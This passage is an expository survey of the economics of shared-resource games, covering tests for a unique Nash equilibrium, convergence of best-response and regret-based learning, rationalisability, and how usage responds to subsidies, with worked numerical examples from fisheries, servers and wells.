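The server example, with its return of 1 − 1/(9 − X) per job, satisfies both conditions. The backward reply is (9 − X)(8 − X) for totals X between 6 and 8. With two users, the equilibrium total must solve 2(9 − X)(8 − X) = X, which has roots at about 6.61 and 10.89. The second root exceeds the server's capacity of 9, so the only equilibrium is for each user to send about 3.31 jobs a second.

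The second condition allows some economies of scale. A user's marginal cost may fall with usage, as long as it falls more slowly than the average return does. The example with three equilibria violates this limit. Its payoff equals x_i(36 − 3X) minus a cost of 24x_i − 2x_i², so the average return falls by 3 with each unit of total usage, while a user's marginal cost falls by 4 with each unit of their own usage. Whichever user gets large first has such low costs that the other prefers to stay out. Roy and Sabarwal illustrate multiple equilibria with a similar market, in which one of two firms has a lower marginal cost at higher output.

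If the average return stays positive however large total usage becomes, it must eventually flatten out. The second condition then requires every user's cost to be convex. The test therefore allows economies of scale only if the return reaches zero at some point or users have capacity limits.

### When some best responses rise

A contest for a fixed prize fails the first condition when one user makes more than half of the total effort, but its equilibrium is still unique. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, the backward reply is X − X²/100, where X is total effort. It rises until X reaches 50 and then falls. Dividing it by X gives the user's share of the total, 1 − X/100, which always falls as X rises.

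Cornes and Hartley base their method on this share. In equilibrium, the users' shares must add up to one. If each user's share falls continuously as X rises, the shares can add up to one at no more than one value of X, even if a user's amount sometimes rises with X. In the contest with n users, the sum of the shares is n(1 − X/100), which equals one only at X = 100(n − 1)/n. Total effort is therefore 50 with two users and about 67 with three.

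They apply the method to a fishing ground that is open to everyone. Let F(L) be the total catch from total labour L. The catch rises with labour, but each extra hour adds less than the one before. A user who supplies a share b of the labour gets the same share of the catch, so one more hour of work brings that user

bF′(L) + (1 − b)F(L)/L.

A user's reward for another hour of work is a weighted average of the marginal catch, F′(L), and the average catch per hour, F(L)/L. The marginal catch is the smaller of the two, and a larger share of total labour puts more weight on it. More total labour reduces both. Cornes and Hartley assume that a user who already works more and eats more fish wants at least as much fish in return for another hour. If L rises and the user's share stays the same, the reward for another hour falls, but the user requires no less than before, so the share must fall. The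 equilibrium is therefore unique, even though users may have different preferences and their best responses may rise over some range.

For payoffs of the form x_i A(X) − c_i(x_i), a closely related test is whether the total return, X A(X), is concave and every cost is convex. If so, there is at most one equilibrium, provided that A is smooth and strictly falling and that either the total return is strictly concave or all the costs are strictly convex. Murphy, Sherali and Soyster proved this in 1982. *Cournot Equilibrium Uniqueness in Case of Concave Industry Revenue* (von Mouche and Quartieri, 2015) gives a simpler proof, which adds up the marginal payoffs of all the users who use more in the second of two supposed equilibria. It also extends the result to cases like the contest, where the total return is constant and the average return grows without bound as total effort approaches zero.

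One of their examples shows why uniqueness requires some strict curvature. One user's costs are so high that they always stay out. The other user's costs are 1/4 per unit, and the total return also rises by exactly 1/4 per unit between 2 and 3 units. The second user therefore earns the same anywhere in this range, so every usage from 2 to 3 is an equilibrium.

In games that pass this test, a user's best response can still rise with the other's use. In an example from von Mouche and Quartieri, the average return is 1/(X + 1) and each unit costs 1/100. A user's best response is 16 units when the other user uses 3 and 21 when the other uses 8. There is still only one equilibrium because the total return is strictly concave.

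Gaudet and Salant's theorem also allows some backward replies to rise. In von Mouche and Quartieri's version, the slopes of the active users' backward replies must add up to less than one at every equilibrium. The sum of the replies then crosses X from above wherever the two meet. A continuous curve can't do this twice without crossing from below in between, so the two meet at most once. The theorem has further conditions, including that the average return reaches zero at some finite total.

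von Mouche (2025), in *On Cournot Oligopolies with a Biconcave Price Function*, uses a more recent theorem that requires checking only the points where a user's marginal payoff is zero. At any such point, the marginal payoff must fall if x_i rises while X stays fixed. If the user is active, it must also fall if x_i and X rise in the same proportion, so that the user's share stays the same. Under some smoothness conditions, there is then at most one equilibrium with any usage at all.

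One of von Mouche's applications shows that uniqueness may depend on the number of users. The average return is X^(−k), where X is total usage and k is above 1, so the total return falls as usage rises. If costs are convex and marginal cost is positive, there is a unique equilibrium when there are more than k users and no equilibrium otherwise. For example, if each unit costs 1, a user's equilibrium share of total usage must be (1 − X^k)/k. This is always below 1/k, so the shares of k or fewer users can't add up to one.

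### Games without a common total

Users of an irrigation canal or a network of wells respond to different neighbours, so there is no single X to solve for. We need a test that compares whole lists of usages.

The simplest test is whether the best responses form a contraction, meaning that they bring any two lists of usages closer together. This holds if the slopes of each user's best response to the others' usages, taken in absolute value, add up to less than one. Suppose there were two different equilibria, and let d be the largest difference between them in any one user's usage. Since no user's usage differs by more than d, every user's best response would differ by less than d, which contradicts the definition of d. For smooth payoffs, the slope condition is called diagonal dominance, and it requires the second derivative of each user's payoff in their own usage to exceed the sum of the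 cross-derivatives, all in absolute value.

In the running example, each of the n − 1 other users contributes a slope of −1/2, so the test requires (n − 1)/2 to be less than one. This holds for two users but fails for three or more. Measuring the distance between lists differently would not help, because if everyone used one unit more, everyone's best response would fall by (n − 1)/2 units, which is at least one unit when there are three or more users. The equilibrium is still unique, so a game can fail the contraction test without having several equilibria.

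Su and van der Schaar, in *Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games*, develop contraction tests for users who each divide a limited amount of something, such as transmission power, among several channels. Their matrix lists how strongly each pair of users interferes on the channel where that interference is worst. When usage choices are strategic substitutes, the equilibrium is unique if the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is less than one. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix scales some list of numbers without changing their proportions. Earlier work required every interference coefficient to be below 1/(N − 1) for N users. If all the coefficients are equal, the two conditions are the same, so the test still gets harder to pass as users are added.

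Rosen's 1965 paper contains a test that does better in the running example, called diagonal strict concavity. Let g(x) be the list of users' marginal payoffs at a list of usages x. (Rosen also allows each user's marginal payoff to be multiplied by a fixed positive weight.) The condition is that for any two different lists a and b,

Σ (b_i − a_i)(g_i(a) − g_i(b)) > 0.

Roughly, the condition requires marginal payoffs to fall, on balance, in the direction of any move from one list to another. If a and b were both equilibria, no user would gain by moving from a towards b or from b towards a. So for every user, (b_i − a_i)g_i(a) would be at most zero and (b_i − a_i)g_i(b) would be at least zero. The sum would then be at most zero, which contradicts the condition.

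In the running example, g_i(x) is 12 − X − x_i. If z_i is the difference b_i − a_i, the sum in Rosen's condition equals

Σz_i² + (Σz_i)²,

which is positive for any number of users unless the two lists are the same. The contraction test treats every response by the others as if it could push in the worst direction. Rosen's test takes account of the fact that when everyone uses more, everyone's incentive to use more falls.

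But Rosen's test is not always better than the backward-reply test. For smooth payoffs, we can check it by arranging the second derivatives in a matrix and averaging the two cross-derivatives for each pair of users. Suppose two users of the server send 6 and 2.5 jobs a second. Their own second derivatives are −104 and −48, and the cross-derivatives average −72. The test fails because 72² is larger than 104 × 48, although we have already seen that the server game has only one equilibrium. Watts (1996), in *On the uniqueness of equilibrium in cournot oligopoly and other games*, notes that the conditions of general uniqueness results for concave games become harder to meet as players are added, and therefore develops a separate theorem for games in which users share output in proportion to their inputs.

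If a regulator limits the two users in the running example to 6 units in total, every division of those units is an equilibrium. For each choice of weights, only one division satisfies Rosen's stronger condition for shared limits. With equal weights, the condition requires both users to have the same marginal payoff, which happens only when each uses 3 units. Each would then be willing to pay 3 per unit for permission to use slightly more.

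The lowest-eigenvalue test applies to networks. Suppose user i's best response is a − δ Σ g_ij x_j, or zero if that is negative. Here g_ij is 1 if users i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and δ measures how strongly neighbours affect each other. This game has an exact potential:

P = a Σx_i − ½ Σx_i² − δ Σ_(i<j) g_ij x_i x_j.

If P is strictly concave, it has only one maximum, and every equilibrium is at that maximum. P is strictly concave exactly when 1 + δλ is positive, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. Since λ is negative on any network with at least one link, the test is whether δ times the absolute value of λ is less than one.

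Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, discovered that the lowest eigenvalue matters. They describe it as a measure of how much the network amplifies users' actions. When one user does more, the neighbours do less, which leads their own neighbours to do more, and so on. The lowest eigenvalue measures how well the network supports this alternation.

In the running example, everyone is linked to everyone else and δ is 1/2. The lowest eigenvalue is −1 for any number of users, so the test always passes. The highest eigenvalue is n − 1, which makes the contraction test fail.

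| Test | Condition in the running example | Number of users for which it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Falling backward replies | −1 < −1/2 ≤ 0 | Any |
| Contraction | (n − 1)/2 < 1 | At most two |
| Diagonal strict concavity | Σz_i² + (Σz_i)² > 0 | Any |
| Lowest eigenvalue | 1/2 × 1 < 1 | Any |

Wells around a lake, where each well affects only its two neighbours, show how the shape of a network matters.

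| Number of wells | Lowest eigenvalue | Passes if δ is below | Contraction passes if δ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

Suppose a is 12 and δ is 0.75. With three wells, the only equilibrium is for each owner to pump 4.8 units. With four wells, pumping 4.8 units each is still an equilibrium, but so are (12, 0, 12, 0) and (0, 12, 0, 12), because heavy and light pumping can alternate around a ring of four wells but not three.

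The potential requires reciprocal links and linear best responses. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) does not assume a particular form for payoffs. Uniqueness there depends on how the lowest eigenvalue compares with the concavity of users' payoffs and the strength of their interaction.

### Whole units

All these tests assume that usage is divisible. If users in the running example must choose whole units, x is a best response when neither one unit more nor one unit less would be better. The backward replies to a total of X are then 11 − X, 12 − X and 13 − X, excluding negative values. With two users, the replies add up to X only when X is 8, which gives the three equilibria already mentioned, (4, 4), (3, 5) and (5, 3).

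Total usage is still unique here, but not with four users. The lists (3, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 2, 2) are both equilibria, with totals of 9 and 10. These lists are also ranked, which is possible because the second user is indifferent between 2 and 3 units when the others use 7.

The game can have several equilibria even if nobody is indifferent. Suppose the net return for two users is 13.2 − X instead of 12 − X. The best response to 4 units is 5, which earns 21, while 4 would earn 20.8. The best response to 5 units is 4. So (4, 5) and (5, 4) are both equilibria, and no equilibrium has equal usage. If usage were divisible, each user would choose 4.4 units.

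The backward-reply argument requires the best response to fall by less than one unit when the other user goes from 4 units to 5. It falls by a whole unit, so the argument fails. The downward jump that a fixed cost creates causes the same problem.

The differences between these equilibria are small compared with those in the example with payoffs x_i(12 − x_i − 3x_j). With two users and whole units, each user is within one unit of the divisible equilibrium. These differences may not matter much to someone who wants to know roughly how crowded a fishery will be, but they matter to the user who gets 3 units instead of 5.

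### A resource that may fail

Heavy use can make some resources collapse. *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes* (2018) describes a model in which each user splits an endowment of 1 between a safe option, which returns 1 per unit, and a shared resource, which fails with a probability p(X) that depends on total investment X. *A Fragile multi-CPR Game* (2021) reports that Hota, Garg and Sundaram proved that this game has a unique equilibrium "under some mild assumptions". Users in their model judge risks as in prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people think in terms of gains and losses and usually mind losses more.

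We can prove a version of the result with the backward reply. Suppose that:

- The resource returns a constant r per unit, with r above 1, if it survives, and nothing if it fails.
- The probability of failure starts at zero, rises smoothly at a constant or increasing rate, and reaches one when total investment is 1.
- Users compare the outcome with what the safe option would have paid. A gain of z is worth z^α to them and a loss of z is worth −kz^α, where α is above 0 and at most 1, and k is positive.

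A user who invests x_i gains (r − 1)x_i if the resource survives and loses x_i if it fails. The expected value is x_i^α f(X), where

f(X) = (1 − p(X))(r − 1)^α − k p(X).

Users invest only when f is positive. The logarithm of the payoff is then strictly concave in x_i, so each user has one best response. Setting the marginal payoff to zero gives the backward reply

x_i = α f(X) / (−f′(X)).

As X rises, f falls, because failure becomes more likely. The denominator never falls, because the probability of failure rises at a constant or increasing rate. The backward reply therefore falls, so there is only one equilibrium. The equilibrium is still unique if users have different values of α and k, so some may fear losses much more than others.

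If r is 3, p(X) = X, and users care only about the average outcome, then α and k are both 1 and f is 2 − 3X. This is the running example with different numbers. Two users invest 4/9 in total, which is also the probability that the resource fails. If they count losses twice as heavily as gains, so that k is 2, they invest 1/3 in total.

*A Fragile multi-CPR Game* extends the model to users who invest in several fragile resources at once, and proves a weaker result. An equilibrium exists, and if there are more users than resources, the set of equilibria has measure zero. A random investment plan would then almost certainly not be an equilibrium, but there could still be infinitely many.

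## Checking whether users' adjustments lead to the equilibrium

Even when a game has only one equilibrium, users who start somewhere else may never reach it. With three users, the only equilibrium of the running example is 3 units each. Suppose nobody uses the resource at first, and in every round each user responds optimally to what the other two did in the previous round. All three jump to 6 units. For each user, the other two now use 12 units in total, so all three drop to zero. In the next round they return to 6, and the cycle repeats forever.

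### When everyone responds at once

Let e_i be the amount by which user i's usage exceeds its equilibrium level, negative if it falls short. The best response has a slope of −1/2, so user i's deviation in the next round is −1/2 times the sum of the others' current deviations. If all n users are off by the same amount e, each of them is next off by

−((n − 1)/2) e.

With two users, each adjustment multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by −1/2, so they overshoot in alternate directions but get closer each time. With three, the factor is −1, so the deviation changes sign without shrinking. With four, the factor is −3/2, so the deviation changes sign and grows.

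Unequal starting points do not change this. If one user has 2 units more than another, the total used by everyone else is 2 units lower for that user, who therefore chooses 1 unit more in the next round. As long as nobody is at zero, differences between users halve every round, until only the common deviation is left.

With linear demand and constant unit costs, the Cournot equilibrium is stable with two sellers, oscillatory with three and unstable with more, according to the summary by Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012). Theocharis published this result in 1960, and Palander had found much the same in 1939.

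Usage stays bounded even when the equilibrium is unstable, because nobody can use less than zero. Suppose four users each start at 2.5 units, slightly above their equilibrium of 2.4. Over the next four rounds, each user moves to 2.25, 2.63, 2.06 and then 2.91. The swings keep growing until the ninth round, when everyone uses nothing. After that, each user alternates between 6 units and 0.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, prove that simultaneous best responses end up either at the equilibrium or in a cycle of two rounds when the price is linear and unit costs are constant, even if costs differ between firms. Their proof uses the fact that best responses reverse order. If everyone uses at least as much in round A as in round B, then everyone uses no more in the round after A than in the round after B, and the original order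 returns one round later. They find two such rounds an even number of rounds apart. Usage compared at that interval then either never falls or never rises, so it converges. A case-by-case argument rules out cycles longer than two rounds.

Not everyone has to drop out in such a cycle. Suppose one user in the running example can earn 1 per unit elsewhere, for a net return of 12 − X, and three others can earn 6, for a net return of 7 − X. If the first user puts in 3 units and the others put in none, the best responses are 6 units for the first user and 2 for each of the others. The best responses to those amounts are again 3 units for the first user and none for the others. At the equilibrium, the first user would put in 5.4 units and the others 0.4 each.

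For other payoffs, the slope s of the best response at the equilibrium replaces −1/2, and the factor becomes (n − 1)s. Subtracting x_i² from each user's payoff in the running example changes the slope to −1/4, so the adjustments converge with four users, and five is the borderline case. This is the same contraction test used for uniqueness. If a game passes it, simultaneous best responses lead to the equilibrium from any starting point.

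Su and van der Schaar give a similar test for networks in which users divide power among channels. Their spectral-radius condition guarantees that the equilibrium is unique and that users' adjustments converge to it, whether users update together or in turn. The remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The radius must be below 1 if all the interference coefficients have the same sign, and below 1/2 if the signs are mixed. The limit is looser when the signs agree because a user with a fixed total can add power to one channel only by taking it from another, and the effects of the two changes on other users partly cancel.

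### Taking turns

Now let the three users move one at a time, each responding to the others' latest usage.

| Move | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Potential P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| User 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 45 |
| User 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 47.25 |
| User 1 | 3.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 52.31 |
| User 2 | 3.75 | 3.375 | 1.5 | 52.45 |
| User 3 | 3.75 | 3.375 | 2.4375 | 53.33 |

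They approach 3 units each. The last column is the exact potential from the existence proof, which also explains the convergence:

1. As a function of x_i alone, P is a parabola that peaks at user i's best response. A move of length d to the best response raises P by d². User 1's second move, from 6 to 3.75, raises it by 2.25², or about 5.06.
2. P can never exceed 54, so the squares of all the moves add up to at most 54. The moves must therefore shrink towards zero.
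3. Any list that the users keep returning to, or keep coming close to, must be one at which nobody wants to move. The only such list is the equilibrium.

Users have to move one at a time, but the order doesn't matter, provided that nobody waits longer than some fixed number of turns. If all three users start at zero, any one of them switching to 6 alone would raise P by 36, but if all three switch together, P stays at 0.

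If the game has several equilibria, the order in which users adjust can decide which one they reach. In the earlier example with a fixed cost of 10, when all three users start at zero, the first to move takes 6 units and the other two stay out. The process stops after that one move, at an equilibrium where only the first mover is active.

### How far the argument extends

Few shared-resource games have an exact potential, but a much weaker condition is enough for users to reach an equilibrium by taking turns. The condition is that best responses cannot cycle when users who are not already responding optimally switch one at a time. Kukushkin proved in 2004 that finite games of strategic substitutes meet this condition when each user responds to the others' total. Later work by Kukushkin and by Jensen extended the result to the other aggregates that guarantee an equilibrium exists, such as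 reciprocal weighted sums.

If users have finitely many options, the absence of cycles guarantees that they reach an equilibrium after a finite number of moves, because they can't keep moving to new lists of choices forever. This covers skippers who choose whole numbers of boats and pay different licence fees, and users who send whole jobs to the server.

When usage is divisible, Kukushkin warns that the absence of cycles alone implies little. In one of his examples, two users each choose an amount between 0 and 1. Their best responses are decreasing, with jumps, and the only equilibrium has user 1 choosing 1 and user 2 choosing 0. If user 1 starts at 0 and user 2 at 1, they move in turn to 1/4 and 3/4, then to 3/8 and 5/8, and so on towards 1/2 each. But 1/2 each is not an equilibrium, because user 2's best response to exactly 1/2 is 1/4. If the users could complete this infinite sequence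 and start again from 1/2 each, the next sequence would approach the equilibrium. Users who make one move at a time never complete the first sequence, so they stay near 1/2 each.

Continuous best responses rule this out, because nobody then wants to move from a list that the moves approach. Jensen's theorem has a condition of this kind, while Kukushkin's version without it guarantees only the weaker kind of convergence in the example.

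Users may also improve their payoffs without finding the best response. *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games* (Dindoš and Mezzetti, 2006) studies users who move at random towards better replies. Each user's payoff is quasi-concave and depends on their own usage and the total. The paper proves that this process converges to an equilibrium from any starting point under conditions that include strategic substitutes.

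### How long it takes

When three users take turns in a fixed order, each new deviation from equilibrium is −1/2 times the sum of the previous two. In the long run, the error shrinks to about 0.71 of its size with each move, so a full round removes about 65 per cent of it.

Yakov Babichenko's *Fast Convergence of Best-Reply Dynamics in Aggregative Games* (2018) gives a more general bound for games with many users who each have little influence on the others. It constructs a best-reply process that reaches an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. The number of steps this takes grows only slightly faster than the number of users, and no better rate is possible in general. The process then stays at approximate equilibria in all but an exponentially small share of periods.

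For divisible usage, *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) reports that Babichenko's bound is on the order of n log n/ε² steps for n users. After that many steps, the gain a user could still get by switching is at most proportional to ε and to how steeply payoffs respond to choices. For a given ε, each user needs to move only about log n times on average, but halving ε quadruples the bound. The bound applies to Babichenko's process, not to every order in which users might take turns.

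### Moving part of the way

Users who all move at once can still converge if they move cautiously. Suppose each user closes only a fraction λ of the gap between current usage and the best response. A common deviation of e then becomes (1 − λ)e from the part of the old usage that the user keeps, plus −λ((n − 1)/2)e from the response. Together these give

(1 − λ(n + 1)/2) e.

The deviation shrinks if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires

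λ < 4/(n + 1).

Differences between users are multiplied by 1 − λ/2 each round, so they die out. Two users can make full moves and still converge, while three converge for any λ below 1. Seven users must move less than half the way each round, and 99 must move less than 4 per cent of the way. Setting λ to 2/(n + 1) removes the common deviation in a single round. For example, three users who start at zero and move halfway towards 6 reach the equilibrium of 3 in one round.

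This calculation assumes that nobody's best response is stuck at zero, but the limit is the same if somebody's is. In each round the potential rises by at least

λ(2 − λ(n + 1)/2)

times the sum of the squared gaps between users' current usage and their best responses. This is positive exactly when λ is below 4/(n + 1), so the argument for turn-taking applies here too.

Liu and colleagues credit Fisher (1961) with showing how much the speed of adjustment matters in markets with several firms. Users can also be cautious in how they update their expectations. Suppose they respond fully to a forecast of the others' usage, and after each round correct the forecast by a fraction λ of its error. As long as everyone stays active, their usage follows the same path as with partial moves. Ibrahim et al. (2021) likewise report that the equilibrium in linear Cournot markets stays stable as firms enter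 if the adjustment is small enough.

The limit on λ weakens this defence of the equilibrium because it tightens as users join. A skipper has no obvious reason to change plans more slowly because the fishery has 99 boats instead of 9. Staggered decisions are more plausible, since boats come in for repairs and contracts expire at different times.

### Whether reasoning is enough

Users who choose only once cannot adjust, but they may still reach the equilibrium by reasoning about one another. This requires that they all know the payoffs and know that everyone responds optimally to some expectation of what the others will do, that they all know that everyone knows both of these things, and so on.

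Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, worked out what such users can conclude. We first remove every usage that is not a best response to anything the others could do. We then remove every usage that is not a best response to anything the others have left, and repeat. The usages that survive every round are rationalisable. (Bernheim calls them point-rationalisable when, as here, each user expects the others to choose definite amounts.)

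With two users in the running example, each round halves the range:

| Round of removal | Lowest usage left | Highest usage left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.375 |

Only 4 survives every round, so reasoning alone selects the equilibrium.

With three users, the first round removes every choice above 6. Later rounds remove nothing, because the other two users can still use anything from 0 to 12 in total, and the best responses to those totals range from 6 down to 0. For example, a user can justify choosing 5 by expecting the others to use 1 unit each. Each of them would choose 1 if they expected the other two users to choose 5 each. Everyone in this chain of expectations responds optimally, although the expectations contradict one another. Bernheim showed this for a market with linear demand and at least three firms, where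 any output from zero to the monopoly output is rationalisable. He notes that the extreme outputs rest on extreme and perhaps improbable conjectures.

Borgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, ask whether this depends on adding firms to a market of fixed size. They let demand grow in proportion to the number of firms and assume that marginal costs rise with output. In a large enough market, repeatedly eliminating dominated outputs leaves only the equilibrium if the "cobweb" process, in which producers always expect last period's price to persist, converges. If it does not converge, a range of outputs survives.

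If the resource grows with the number of users n, so that the net return is 12 − X/n, and each user i also has a cost of kx_i², the factor for simultaneous responses becomes −(n − 1)/(2 + 2kn).

- If k is 1, the factor stays between −1/2 and 0 for any number of users, and reasoning selects the equilibrium.
- If k is 1/4, it reaches −1 with six users, and from then on reasoning does not select it.
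- If k is 0, as in the running example, the factor is −(n − 1)/2 whatever the size of the resource.

### Why cycles and reasoning are connected

In each of these cases, users can reason their way to the equilibrium exactly when simultaneous best responses converge. The same is true of games with strategic substitutes in general. Suppose best responses are unique and continuous, and let f map each list of usages to the list of best responses to it. Since f reverses order, applying it twice preserves order.

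1. Start from the list in which everyone uses the least they can. Applying f twice can't lead to a lower list, so repeating this gives a rising sequence, which approaches some list a.
2. The lists in between, after an odd number of steps, fall towards some list b that is at least as high as a.
3. In each round of removal, a user's lowest surviving usage is the best response to the others' highest, and the highest is the best response to their lowest. These bounds approach a and b too.
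4. By continuity, f turns a into b and b into a. If a and b are the same, that list is the only equilibrium and nothing else survives. If they differ, they form a cycle of two rounds, and both survive.

Roy and Sabarwal (2012) conclude in *Characterizing Stability Properties in Games with Strategic Substitutes* that an analyst has to follow only one path. If simultaneous best responses converge from the lowest or the highest point, then every adaptive process converges to the same equilibrium. Roughly, a process is adaptive if users eventually stop choosing usages that make no sense given how the others have recently behaved. That one path converges exactly when the game is dominance solvable, meaning that only one list of usages survives repeated removal of usages that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Borgers and Janssen explain that this removes the same usages as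 Bernheim's procedure when usage is a single number and payoffs have a single peak.

*A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (2007) shows that a game of strategic substitutes is dominance-solvable if and only if exactly one list returns to itself after two applications of f. With two users in the running example, applying f twice turns x_1 into 3 + x_1/4, so only 4 returns to itself. With three users who all choose x, applying f once gives 6 − x and applying it again gives x. Every list of three equal choices from 0 to 6 therefore returns to itself, although only one of these lists is an equilibrium.

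Milgrom and Roberts showed that games of strategic complements are dominance-solvable whenever the equilibrium is unique, so these games need no such extra test. *Rationalizability, adaptive dynamics, and the correspondence principle in games with strategic substitutes* stresses the contrast with substitutes, where dominance solvability implies a unique equilibrium but not the reverse.

Roy and Sabarwal's criterion requires every adaptive process to converge, including the one in which all users move at once. A game can therefore fail the criterion and still converge under the way its users actually adjust, as happens when three users take turns.

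### Learners who keep track of regret

Users who alternate between 0 and 6 for years would presumably notice that they are losing. Each loses 36 when all three use 6 and gets nothing when all use 0, for an average payoff of −18. A user who had chosen 3 in every round would have averaged 9 if the other two had kept alternating.

The difference, 27, is the user's regret, which is the average payoff of the best fixed usage in hindsight minus the average payoff the user got. Many learning rules make regret vanish over time whatever other users do. To find out where such learners end up, we need two concepts broader than Nash equilibrium.

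Suppose an app draws a list of usages at random, from a distribution that everybody knows, and tells each user only their own entry.

- The distribution is a **correlated equilibrium** if no user who hears a recommendation can gain by choosing something else, given that the others follow theirs.
- It is a **coarse correlated equilibrium** if no user can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the app and always choose one fixed usage.

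Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Even without an app, if every user's regret vanishes, the record of how often they have played each list approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. It approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria if a more detailed kind of regret also vanishes. This regret measures how much better a user would have done by choosing, say, 4 every time they chose 5.

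Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, survey when these sets contain only one member. They cite Neyman's (1997) result that a potential game with a strictly concave potential has only one correlated equilibrium. The running example has such a potential for any number of users, and its costs are linear, so Neyman's result applies to it.

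A direct proof is short. Let z_i be user i's equilibrium usage minus the recommended usage. In a correlated equilibrium, no user can gain by shifting every recommendation slightly towards the equilibrium, so z_i times user i's marginal payoff is at most zero on average. Added up over all users, these products equal

Σz_i² + (Σz_i)²,

the same expression as in Rosen's uniqueness test. It can't be at most zero on average unless every z_i is always zero. Learners who have no regret of the detailed kind therefore end up close to 3 units each in almost every round, even though simultaneous best responses never get there and reasoning rules out nothing below 6.

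### What linear costs leave open

Vanishing ordinary regret implies less. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009) studied socially concave games, in which some weighted sum of the users' payoffs is concave and each user's payoff is convex in the others' choices. If the game is strictly socially concave, learners with vanishing regret converge to a single list of payoffs. According to Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, these results imply that linear Cournot markets with strictly convex costs have a unique coarse correlated equilibrium.

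The running example narrowly misses the strict version. The payoffs add up to X(12 − X), which does not change when usage moves from one user to another. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's own test leads to the same conclusion. For a finite game, they prove that an equilibrium without randomising is the only coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if a certain sum is negative at every other list. The sum adds up how much better each user does than they would by switching to their equilibrium usage, with suitable positive weights. In a symmetric game the weights can be equal. If X* is total usage at the equilibrium, the sum for the running example is

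−(X − X*)²,

which is zero, not negative, at any list with the right total.

Suppose two users alternate, one using 8 units of the resource while the other uses none. The active user nets 32, so each averages 16. A user who always chose the same amount would face an average of 4 from the other and could average at most 16. Neither user has any regret, so an equal mixture of (8, 0) and (0, 8) is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a user who is told to choose 8 knows that the other will choose 0 and would rather choose 6.

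By the same formula, the average of (X − X*)² over all rounds is at most the sum of the users' regrets. As regret vanishes, total usage comes close to its equilibrium level in almost every round. Each user's average usage also approaches the equilibrium amount, s. When the total is X*, the net return per unit is s, so a user who averages m units earns sm. The best fixed usage would have earned (s + m)²/4, which is more unless m equals s. Only the way users divide the total in each round remains undetermined.

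A strictly convex cost closes this gap. With an added cost of x_i², the sum becomes

−(X − X*)² − Σ(x_i − x_i*)²,

where x_i* is user i's usage at the new equilibrium. It is negative at every list except the equilibrium, so ordinary regret is now enough to bring every user's usage close to the equilibrium in almost every round. Contests show that strategic substitutes are not essential for this. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that a two-player contest in a broad class has a unique coarse correlated equilibrium whenever it has a Nash equilibrium in which each player's effort is the only best response.

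They are mainly interested in intermediaries, such as platforms and cartels, to which players hand over their decisions. Coarse correlated equilibria are the outcomes that an intermediary can sustain if it cannot punish players who opt out. In the running example, every such outcome has the same total usage as the Nash equilibrium, so such an intermediary could decide whose turn it is but not reduce overuse.

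## Predicting how usage responds to taxes, shocks and new users

Suppose users are at an equilibrium when a regulator taxes usage, fuel gets cheaper for one skipper, or a new boat arrives. If a change makes everyone want to use more, users' responses to one another reinforce the increase under strategic complements but counteract it under strategic substitutes. For example, if a regulator subsidises two skippers who share a fishing ground, the subsidy gives each a reason to fish more, but each also has a reason to fish less because the other is fishing more.

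If a change raises everyone's incentive to use the resource and each user has a unique best response, usage can't fall for some users without rising for at least one other. If nobody used more than before, everyone would have a stronger incentive and face no more usage by the others, so nobody would use less either. Roy and Sabarwal credit Villas-Boas (1997) with a result of this kind.

### Direct and indirect effects

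Roy and Sabarwal (2010) determine when everyone's usage goes up by comparing two effects on each user. The direct effect is the change in the user's best response if the others don't change their usage. The indirect effect is the user's reaction to the others' direct effects, and it works in the opposite direction.

To compare them, start from the old equilibrium, x*, and let incentives rise.

1. Find each user's best response to x* under the new conditions. Call this list y. It is at least as high as x* for every user.
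2. Find each user's best response to y, again under the new conditions. Call this list z.
3. If z is at least as high as x* for every user, the game has a new equilibrium in which nobody uses less than before.

Best responses fall as others use more, so the best response to any list between x* and y is at most y, the best response to x*, and at least z, the best response to y. Since z is at least x*, the best response to any list in this range is also in the range. If best responses are continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium there.

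The test shows that one new equilibrium is at least as high as the old one, x*, but not that all of them are. To show that all of them are, Roy and Sabarwal look at the lists that are unchanged after users respond twice under the new conditions. Every new equilibrium is such a list, so if the smallest such list is at least as high as x*, every new equilibrium is too.

### A subsidy that lowers one user's usage

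Roy and Sabarwal apply this to their two-user fishery, where the outside options earn r_1 and r_2 per unit. A policy scales both returns by 1 − t, so a higher t makes the shared resource relatively more attractive. They call this a subsidy to using the resource. User i's payoff is

(1 − t)r_i(e_i − x_i) + x_i(a − bX).

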